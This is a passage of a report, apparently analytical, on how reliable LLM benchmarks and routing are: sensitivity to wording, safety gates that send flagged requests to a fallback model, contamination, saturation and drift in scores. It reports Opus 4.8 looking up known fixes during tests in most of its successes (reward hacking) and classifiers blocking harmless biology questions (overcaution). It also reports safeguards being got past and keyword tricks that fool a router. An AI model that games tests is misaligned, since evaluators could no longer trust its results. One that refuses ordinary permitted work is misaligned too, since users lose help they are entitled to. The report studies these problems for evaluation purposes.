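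Human annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of them. Even a small error rate matters, because one faulty rewrite can make the results for a request seem to depend on its wording. If the 2% of TruthfulQA pairs where the annotators and the checks disagreed were different questions, a request with eight rewrites would have about a 15% chance of having at least one faulty rewrite (1 − 0.98⁸).

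### How often wording decided the result

The study sorts each model's requests into those it got right in every wording, in none, or in only some. The table gives the median across models for each column separately, so the last column is not exactly the difference between the two before it.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Depends on wording |
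|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

On TruthfulQA, the typical model answered about half of the questions correctly in their original wording, but it got fewer than a fifth right in all of their wordings. Faulty rewrites could account for at most about 15 of the 55 points, so most of the effect is probably real. Most models got most SimpleQA questions wrong however they were worded, so the low figure for SimpleQA is not a sign of stability.

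These shares also depend on how many wordings the researchers tried. Adding an eleventh wording can move a request from "right in every wording" to "depends on wording", but never the reverse. The label "depends on wording" covers both a model that fails one wording in ten and one that fails nine, so a request with that label may still be fairly safe.

On 15.3% of TruthfulQA requests and 11.3% of MMLU requests, the result on the original wording was the opposite of the result on most wordings. Of the GSM8K problems it failed in the original wording, the median model solved 64% in at least one other wording, but only 28% in most wordings. Someone who studies a model's individual mistakes to learn what it doesn't know could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

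Accuracy on the original wording and mean accessibility ranked the models in almost the same order on every benchmark, which supports using an overall score to separate strong models from weak ones. The choice of metric mattered more when models had similar scores. Access@5 and Reliable@5 gave opposite rankings for 53% of the 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by no more than two points.

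This figure is less dramatic than it sounds. When two models' means are almost equal, the formulas make a reversal likely, however small the differences. Both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and both were statistically significant in 8 of those 11. The largest reversal was between two old models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their mean accessibility on MMLU differed by less than 0.1 points, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

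On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the very small Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same mean accessibility. GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed, but 6.8 points behind when one success was enough. Qwen3 could eventually solve more of the requests, but it needed an average of 1.92 attempts for each one it could solve, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-Mini. A buyer choosing between them would have to weigh solving more requests against making about 28% more calls for each.

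### Rewording compared with asking again

Some of this variation could be chance, because a model may give different answers to the same wording. To separate the effect of wording from chance, Faghih and colleagues gave four models about 400 requests from three benchmarks, with each request worded seven ways. They collected five answers to every wording at a temperature of 0.7.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Chance therefore explains a little over a third of the differences between wordings. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

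Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Pass@5 normally repeats one wording, so it tends to understate what a user could get by rephrasing. A score that requires every repeat to succeed overstates how dependable users will find the model.

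Results vary somewhat even without deliberate randomness. When the researchers ran GSM8K twice with identical settings, the accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of requests changed, depending on the model. The study's figure of about 20% for that benchmark may therefore include some requests whose accessibility changed because of the hosting software rather than the wording.

A tester can measure the effect of wording without a much larger budget, because testing two wordings of half the requests takes as many queries as testing one wording of all of them. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 requests, this design estimated mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within five points for every model in at least 95% of simulated samples. It worked less well on the smaller benchmarks, where halving the number of requests leaves too few.

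### Whether the findings apply to frontier models

Many of the models in the accessibility study were small or old, so the 55% and 37% shares may not hold for current frontier models. The study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and its newest model was GPT-5.4-Mini.

In the study, moving up one size within a model family reduced the average wording-dependent share from 28.0% to 16.8% on GSM8K and from 38.8% to 34.3% on MMLU, but only from 55.6% to 54.4% on TruthfulQA. Stronger models may therefore become dependable on school mathematics long before they do on questions about common misconceptions.

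Switching on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models lowered the wording-dependent share on GSM8K from 25.9% to 19.1%, but raised it from 34.7% to 48.9% on MMLU, where accuracy fell by only three points. Nearly all current frontier models reason before they answer, so newer models are not necessarily less sensitive to wording on every subject.

Direct tests of stronger models are fewer and less careful. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) gave GPT-5 equivalent rewordings of questions it had already answered correctly. Across the test sets, GPT-5 got between 4.5% and 10% of single rewordings wrong, and its worst-case failure rate was between 12% and 26%. Both figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary users, because the rewordings came from a system designed to probe for failures. The test also started only from correct answers, some of which were lucky, so asking again in the same words would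 have produced some failures too.

*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that rewording the questions changed how the systems ranked. On the reworded questions, GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, ahead of the specialised search system, which scored 66. Opus 4.7 had written the rewordings, and their style may have made them easier for it to answer. The reworded set also contained only simple questions, so the change in ranking may have had little to do with wording.

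Other recent work found smaller effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, found no statistically reliable change in four models' average behaviour across 262 checked rewordings. This fits the earlier finding that averages are stable, but it does not show how many individual answers changed. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to judge whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation. Between 84% and 89% of its judgements stayed the same when the instructions were reworded.

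*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) covers the newest models. In this benchmark, a model describes a creature from another planet and is scored from 0 to 10 on how many of the creature's features differ in kind from those of Earth animals. Across six wordings of the request, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus 5.5 led by 1.2 points under the original wording but trailed by 0.6 when the prompt said the creature had "evolved" on its planet.

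Some of these wordings probably ask for slightly different things. All ten models scored higher when the prompt said "organism" instead of "creature", perhaps because "organism" also suggests plants and microbes. Since every model shifted in the same direction, the result suggests a change in meaning rather than unstable models. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen collected only ten answers per model for each new wording, so chance explains some of the changes in rank. Their results are a good reason to test several wordings of creative tasks, but they cannot show how often phrasing would cause a frontier model to get a factual question wrong.

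### When wording affects the gate

On a gated system, wording can also affect which model answers. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to flag some requests that are probably harmless, a range Anthropic calls a safety margin in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). One harmless wording of a question can fall inside this margin and another outside it, so that an Opus model answers the first and Fable 5 answers the second.

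On the day Fable 5 came out, the computational biologist Rob Patro asked it to help rewrite salmon, his program for analysing RNA sequencing data, in another programming language (Patro 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). The system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. His lab had already rewritten several similar programs with Opus models. The flag was a false positive, since the task was ordinary software work, and the classifier may have reacted to the genomics vocabulary in his long description.

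A small independent test soon after the launch found many more cases. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 through Claude Code on 120 harmless MMLU exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
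| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, and another asked how long muscles take to restore their energy reserves after hard exercise. In three subjects, some questions were answered and others were not, so the broad topic alone did not determine the result. The test used only one wording of each question, so it cannot separate the effect of phrasing from that of content. Anthropic has since reduced biology false positives considerably, so these results apply only to the system as it was then.

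Anthropic acknowledges on its help pages for Fable and for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that the safeguards catch some legitimate requests, and says that editing a message before retrying often helps. This suggests that phrasing plays a part. Because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, the same harmless sentence may go through in one conversation and trigger a fallback in another. Testers therefore have a reason to start each question in a fresh session.

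A tester would have to send several checked wordings of each harmless question to measure the effect of phrasing alone. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces a set of about 10,000 prompts for a similar purpose, grouping harmless requests with close paraphrases to find cases where a model accepts one and refuses another. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording in English had little effect on most safeguard models, but a polite, wordy style raised the false-positive rate of one small model and lowered that of another, each by three to five points. Routers can also be sensitive to dialect and register. None of these results gives a rate for Fable 5's classifiers.

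Even a low rate of flagging would matter to some users. Suppose a model can answer a harmless question in every wording, but the gate flags one wording in ten. A developer with no fallback would see an accessibility of 0.9, and the chance that five customers with five different wordings all get an answer would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a fallback model answered the flagged wording correctly, the blended figure would return to 100%, and only the record of which model answered would show the effect of wording. Evaluators who test several wordings on a gated system therefore need to record, for each wording, whether the answer was correct and which model gave it.

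## How scores go out of date

Even a careful record of the question's wording, the answer and the model describes a system only on the date of the test. Later, the test may stop being a useful measure of capability, the conditions of the run may change, or the developer may change the system that users reach under the same name. All three can move a score in the same way, so a tester needs a separate check for each.

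### When the test loses its value

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was a standard measure of coding ability from its release in August 2024. OpenAI, which published it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes faulty tests and contamination (test items or their answers appearing in a model's training data).

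OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests depended on a detail that the task description did not require. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

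Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them from the description alone, no model could fairly score above 83.6%. Anthropic measured 95% for Fable 5, which means it failed only 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. A strong model might guess some of the missing details from the project's conventions, or it might have seen the answers.

The tasks come from public code repositories that many developers use for training. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

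OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could know only from training. GPT-5 had the answers, so a second AI judge checked that it had not given too much away. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. This method can prove that a model has seen a task, but it does not measure how many points the exposure adds.

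Fresh tasks of the same kind give a rough estimate. Mercor compares scores on the public benchmark with scores on its own extended version:

| Model | Public benchmark | Extended version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% | 17.2 |
| Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% | 11.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | 63.3% | 25.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 67.3% | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7% | 70.7% | 11.0 |

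The new tasks may be harder, but that alone does not easily explain why Grok 4.5, which had the lowest public score, lost the least. Fable 5 also went from leading Opus 5 to trailing it. Contamination or differences in the mix of tasks could explain both results, and Fable 5's gates may have fired more often on the new tasks. Mercor sells private test data, so it has an interest in showing that public tests are unreliable.

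An agent can also find the answer while taking the test. Jain (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*) examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of repair tasks, and found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successes, usually on the public web and sometimes in the project's stored history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. A benchmark can therefore become easier to cheat on as models improve, even if nobody trains on it.

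Cursor has its own private benchmark to promote, and restricting internet access may also have removed some legitimate help. But Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, much closer to the restricted score. A reader who compared Cursor's 87.1% for Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's 80% for Fable 5 would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.8 was the better programmer.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. The true share could be higher, because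 the detailed review did not cover the tasks that the filter had passed.

Strict tests lower scores by rejecting good repairs, and weak tests raise them by accepting incomplete ones, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The gap of about one point between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on this benchmark is much too small to interpret.

### How to recognise saturation

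A test can also stop separating the leading models when every item is sound and secret. This is saturation, and Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the lead of the best model over the fifth-best with the noise in that lead:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

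The index is close to 1 when the lead is small compared with the noise. The researchers treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the two scores are 95% and 92%. With √500, or about 22 tasks, the standard error is 7.4 points, R is 0.41 and the index is 0.85, which the researchers class as high. With all 500 tasks counted, the standard error is 1.6 points and the index is 0.02, which they class as low.

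The study rates 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends heavily on the square-root rule. When the researchers counted every task instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their rating on the five-category scale. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are highly saturated.

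Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The link with size is partly automatic, because the formula gives larger tests a smaller standard error.

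Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Even when secrecy prevents models from memorising answers, they can still become good enough to solve nearly every question.

If a test is valid, a score of 98% still shows that a model can do its tasks even after the test is saturated, and a buyer who needs nothing harder can choose the cheapest model that reaches that score. The score is useless only for ranking the leading models. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, from its September system card because of saturation, and used a harder test that requires working attacks.

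### When the measuring conditions change

The memory and time that a tester allows an agent can determine whether it succeeds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same model, scaffold and tasks each time. The strictest setting stopped a task if it went over its recommended allowance even for a moment, while the loosest had no limit.

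The success rate was six points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one, and failures of the test computers fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly served to prevent crashes, and success rates did not change by more than chance would explain. Many of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the extra resources made the test easier. On a task about fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing many data-science tools. When memory was tight, the installation crashed before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Changing the memory limit can therefore reverse the ranking of two models whose abilities have not changed.

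The effect is smaller on lighter tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched the setups. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but did not measure this.

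Test conditions can change even if nobody edits the test. Terminal-Bench (2026) kept the software environment for each task constant in version 2.0, but some tasks still depended on online material that changed. This was one reason the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. The same model, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 12.1% higher with the repairs.

Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates the versions that followed:

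| Version | Date | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set of tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others revised, new limits |

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with plentiful resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach, so a slow server or heavy traffic affects scores less. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the output limit.

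The team removed two tasks because all the latest models always solved them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of problems with quality or compatibility. It removed the last two because models refused them. Removing a task that a gate blocks raises the gated model's strict score relative to its rivals, although the model's users still face the same gate.

Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 and 42% on version 4.0. The two versions contain different tasks, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse. To distinguish a change in conditions from a change in the model, a tester can rerun an older model whose weights have not changed, ideally an open-weight model on the tester's own computers. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the test or its environment has changed. Running the reference solutions also shows whether a task still works.

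### When the system changes under the same name

In 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In their first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in that test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's default answer. With non-prime numbers included, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The share of the model's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the grader did not remove them. The study showed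 that a system can change greatly within three months, but not that GPT-4 had lost ability. A customer whose software could not handle the new formatting would still have had a problem.

Quality can also fall by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse since early August. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

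A benchmark run would almost certainly have missed the first fault at its original rate. Even if every misdirected request had failed, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. In the worst hour, the loss could have reached 16 points. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Regularly running a fixed set of tasks can reveal large losses, while the statistical identity tests described earlier can detect some changes too small to affect a score.

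### Fable 5's gates from June to November

Anthropic changed Fable 5 deliberately and announced most of the changes. The table draws on its launch post, its later announcements and the September system card.

| Date in 2026 | What changed for the public |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad gates on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a gate on distillation; flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 |
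| June 10 | Anthropic announces that its hidden limits on frontier AI work will become a visible fallback |
| June 12 | Suspension for all users |
| July 1 | Return with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier, with Opus 5 as the fallback |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with fewer false positives and permission to search source code for flaws |
| November | Fable 5.2 |

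The suspension followed a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Outside testers without early access therefore had only about four days to measure Fable 5 as it was at launch.

The order came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

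Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* is the source of both the reported drop of about ten points in July and the APEX-SWE scores described earlier. The scores on the fault-finding tasks are consistent with 300 attempts each before and after the suspension. If the attempts were independent, the 19.3-point fall on those tasks would have a standard error of about four points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

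Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier but does not report how many attempts were diverted to Opus 4.8. Each diverted attempt can remove at most one success, so if the classifier caused the whole fall, it must have newly diverted at least 19% of the fault-finding attempts. The real share would be higher, because Opus 4.8 solves some of the tasks it receives. Counting the diverted attempts would test the explanation directly.

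In September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* listed Fable 5 at 54.2% on the fault-finding tasks, up from 50.33% in July. The rise could be due to chance. The two scores also may not be directly comparable. No whole number of successes in 300 attempts gives 54.2%, so Mercor had probably changed the number of attempts or tasks.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained in July that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. The announced change concerned cybersecurity, and the biology gate had been very broad since June, so some of these users may have run into it for the first time.

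In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should flag, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly on everyday health, education and clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so a professional biologist may have noticed little difference.

The 85% figure appeared again when Fable 5.1 came out. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The Anthropic system card describes Fable 5.1's biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's, so the September figure is probably the August reduction reported again. A reader who applied it twice would calculate a total reduction of nearly 98%.

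These are relative reductions, and Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rates behind them. A 60% cut could be a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. The September system card gives some idea of the remaining level, reporting that Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The September reductions may not hold for Fable 5.2. It kept the same two fallback models, but a gate's threshold can change even when its fallback does not.

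When a gate changes, strict scores go out of date faster than blended scores. In the earlier example, where the success rate was 90% on unflagged tasks and 70% after a fallback, a ten-point rise in the share of flagged tasks lowers the strict score by nine points but the blended score by only two. Vals AI gave Fable 5 a strict score of 55.56% on GPQA Diamond when the gate flagged about 40% of the questions. If the August update cut those flags by 85%, the strict score would rise to about 87%, while the blended score would stay near 93%. The 85% figure comes from a different mix of questions, so the actual rise could be much smaller or larger.

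### Which comparisons survive an update

Some earlier scores remain valid after a benchmark is updated. The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions by how much work a change requires. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means that testers must run the models again because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second number affects only the grading, so testers can regrade the saved answers. A change in the third number covers things like documentation and leaves the old scores valid.

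Adding a new gate does not change the underlying model, so a Mythos 5 score obtained with safeguards off still describes the same weights. If a tester changes only the scoring rule, they can calculate the new score from old logs, provided the logs record which model answered each task. Comparing two models on the same faulty version of a benchmark can still be informative if the faults affect both equally. Equal effects are more plausible for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have seen the same training data, than for models from different companies.

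Scores on topics far from those the changed gate covers may also be unaffected. Fable 5's results on Mercor's office-type tasks barely changed after the suspension, so a law firm, unlike a team that investigates server failures, could reasonably have kept its June score.

A small set of repeated tasks can show which of these positions a user is in. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) run 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, three times on each model. Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs and Fable 5.1 in 58. The difference between the two success rates has a standard error of roughly five percentage points, so the test would probably detect a fall as large as the one on Mercor's fault-finding tasks but could miss a fall of five points. It also has little room to show an improvement, because both models already succeed in over 90% of runs. The cost of running the full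 set fell from $146 to $75.

Repeating the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The tester counts only the tasks whose result has changed:

change = (newly passed − newly failed) ÷ number of tasks

standard error ≈ √(newly passed + newly failed) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose 12 of 100 tasks newly fail and 2 newly pass. The score has fallen by 10 points with a standard error of 3.7, which justifies a full retest. If 6 newly fail and 6 newly pass, the estimated change is zero and the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +7 points, so a user who can tolerate a seven-point loss can keep the old score.

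Ruling out a smaller fall in score takes many more tasks. If about 12% of results change between runs by chance, ruling out a ten-point fall takes about 46 tasks, and ruling out a three-point fall takes about 510. Many full benchmarks are no larger than that.

Changes in a gate take less work to detect because the tester only has to record which model answered, not grade the answers. If a gate that used to flag none of a user's ordinary requests now flags 15% of them, 20 typical requests have a 96% chance of triggering it at least once. For biology, a tester could rerun the 120 harmless exam questions from the June test, 43 of which the classifiers blocked. If blocks fell by 85% equally across topics, about six questions would still be blocked. The rerun could show whether the improvement reached virology as well as school biology.

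## What evidence a routing decision needs

Testing and retesting are worthwhile only if the result could change which model someone uses. Routing means choosing, for each kind of request, the model with the highest expected value after accounting for cost, delay and the harm of errors. A buyer can make this choice once per topic, or a program called a router can make it for every request. A gate with a fallback also routes requests, but based on the risk of misuse rather than the quality of the answer.

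### The decision rule

To compare a cheap, careless model with an expensive, accurate one, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put a dollar price on everything that can go wrong. Their rule comes to choosing the model with the lowest expected loss per request:

expected loss = price + v × t + h × w + k × q

- price is what the model costs to run on the request.
- t is the delay in seconds, and v is what the user would pay to save one second.
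- w is the chance of a wrong answer, and h is what the user would pay to avoid one.
- q is the chance of no answer, and k is what the user would pay to avoid that.

A gate that blocks requests raises q. A gate with a fallback changes the price, the delay and the chance of a wrong answer.

The dollar costs of errors and delays depend on the task. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's notes costs more than $100, while a minute's delay costs about $1. An error in an online shop's search box may cost $1, but even a tenth of a second's delay drives customers away. For medical diagnosis, they start from an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate that one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. That figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital should use a higher one.

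If delay doesn't matter and both models always answer, the more expensive model is the better choice when

h > extra price ÷ reduction in error rate

On Cursor's December leaderboard, Fable 5.2 costs $43.85 more per task at maximum effort than at low effort and solves an additional 7.9% of the tasks. The higher setting pays off only if a failed task costs more than about $555 (43.85 ÷ 0.079).

Zellinger and Thomson found that models that reason at length were the better choice for difficult mathematics questions once an error cost more than $0.01. When each minute of delay cost $10, the threshold rose to $10. They advise organisations to use the most powerful available model for meaningful work, because errors usually cost far more than computing. However, a virologist using Fable 5 rarely gets answers from the most powerful model on the price list.

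### How routers choose a model

The simplest routers follow fixed rules and need no training. A rule might send all code to one model and everything else to another, or send long requests to a stronger model.

A learned classifier predicts from the text of a request which model will do better. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) describes the training of RouteLLM, an open-source example. The training data are 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. One version of RouteLLM gives each model a score for the request, then converts the difference between the scores into the chance that the strong model wins, using the same logistic formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the votes. The operator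 sets a threshold, and requests whose predicted chance is above it go to the strong model.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys several kinds of router. Clustering routers sort requests into groups of similar texts, test every model on examples from each group, and send each new request to the model that did best on its group, after allowing for cost. The operator can add a model by testing it on the groups, without retraining the router. Bandit routers keep learning in use, mostly sending requests to the model that has done best so far but occasionally trying the others.

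A cascade tries a cheap model first. In FrugalGPT, an early example, a small trained model reads the request and the answer and estimates how reliable the answer is. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the request goes to the next model on the list. The user pays for every model that runs, so trying the cheap model first saves money only when

cheap model's price < strong model's price × share of requests that the cheap model settles

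A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the requests it can't settle to a large one. If the cheap model costs a fifth as much as the large one, it has to settle more than 20% of requests for the cascade to save money. Even then, the errors it misses can cost more than the cascade saves. Zellinger and Thomson found that a large model alone usually beat a cascade once an error cost as little as $0.10. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which did better than the large model alone up to an error cost of $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was fairly weak by itself, but its uncertainty was a good guide to which of its answers were wrong.

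Asking a model how confident it is works badly, according to Moslem and Kelleher. Classifiers that read a model's internal states do better but need access to the weights. A cascade can also give up early on requests that no model is likely to get right. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) reports that in tests this cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while raising the share of unanswered requests by 4.1%.

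*LLMRouter* (2026) explains that training data for a router are expensive because the developer needs every candidate's result and cost on every query. For a gated model, the data should also show whether that model or its fallback answered. Otherwise, the router counts the fallback's successes and failures as the gated model's and makes wrong predictions when the provider changes the gate.

### What tests of routers have found

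A router is useful only if it beats the best single model on quality or cost, and many do not. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods using about 400,000 recorded results from 33 models on 21 datasets. Compared with GPT-5, the best of the 13 flagship models, routing at best raised average accuracy by 4%, or cut costs by 31.7% without losing accuracy. Several routers did worse than GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from a different set of models, which may explain part of the gap.

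In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers had similar scores. They did about as well as a policy that used the best model for each dataset, so most of their gain probably came from recognising broad subjects such as mathematics and code. They were poor at finding the right model when few models could answer a question. On the 410 questions that at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time.

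The possible gain from perfect routing can look much larger than it is. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 models on four benchmarks. On GPQA, the best model scored 80.3%, while a perfect router that chose a model with the right answer whenever there was one would have scored 99.6%. Luck probably accounts for some of that gap. The questions have four options, so if 66 models guessed independently, at least one would almost certainly be right.

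Lu and colleagues' basic router did worse than the best single model on three of the four benchmarks, including GPQA. On the fourth, Omni-MATH, it closed about 8% of the gap to perfect routing, but this gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (Kumar and Saminathan, 2026) tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks from four benchmarks. Three of the routers sent all or nearly all tasks to the same class of model. Always using the mid-priced model matched the leading router on three benchmarks and came within 0.3 points on the fourth.

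Kumar and Saminathan compared the one router that varied its choices with a control that chose each class of model as often as the router did but ignored the content of the request. They detected no significant advantage for the router, but their test was too small to rule out a modest one on most of the benchmarks, and they had chosen some of the routers' settings themselves. A buyer can run the same control by shuffling a router's decisions among the tasks and recalculating the score.

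Learned routers can also rely on the wrong features of a request. Kassem and colleagues built the DSC benchmark largely from simple requests, which a weak model can answer as well as a strong one. A RouteLLM router still sent every simple sum and all but one of 540 easy programming problems to GPT-4o, the stronger and more expensive model. The researchers also added mathematical or coding keywords to writing, science and role-play requests that the router had sent to the weak model. With the keywords added, the router sent 98% of these requests to GPT-4o.

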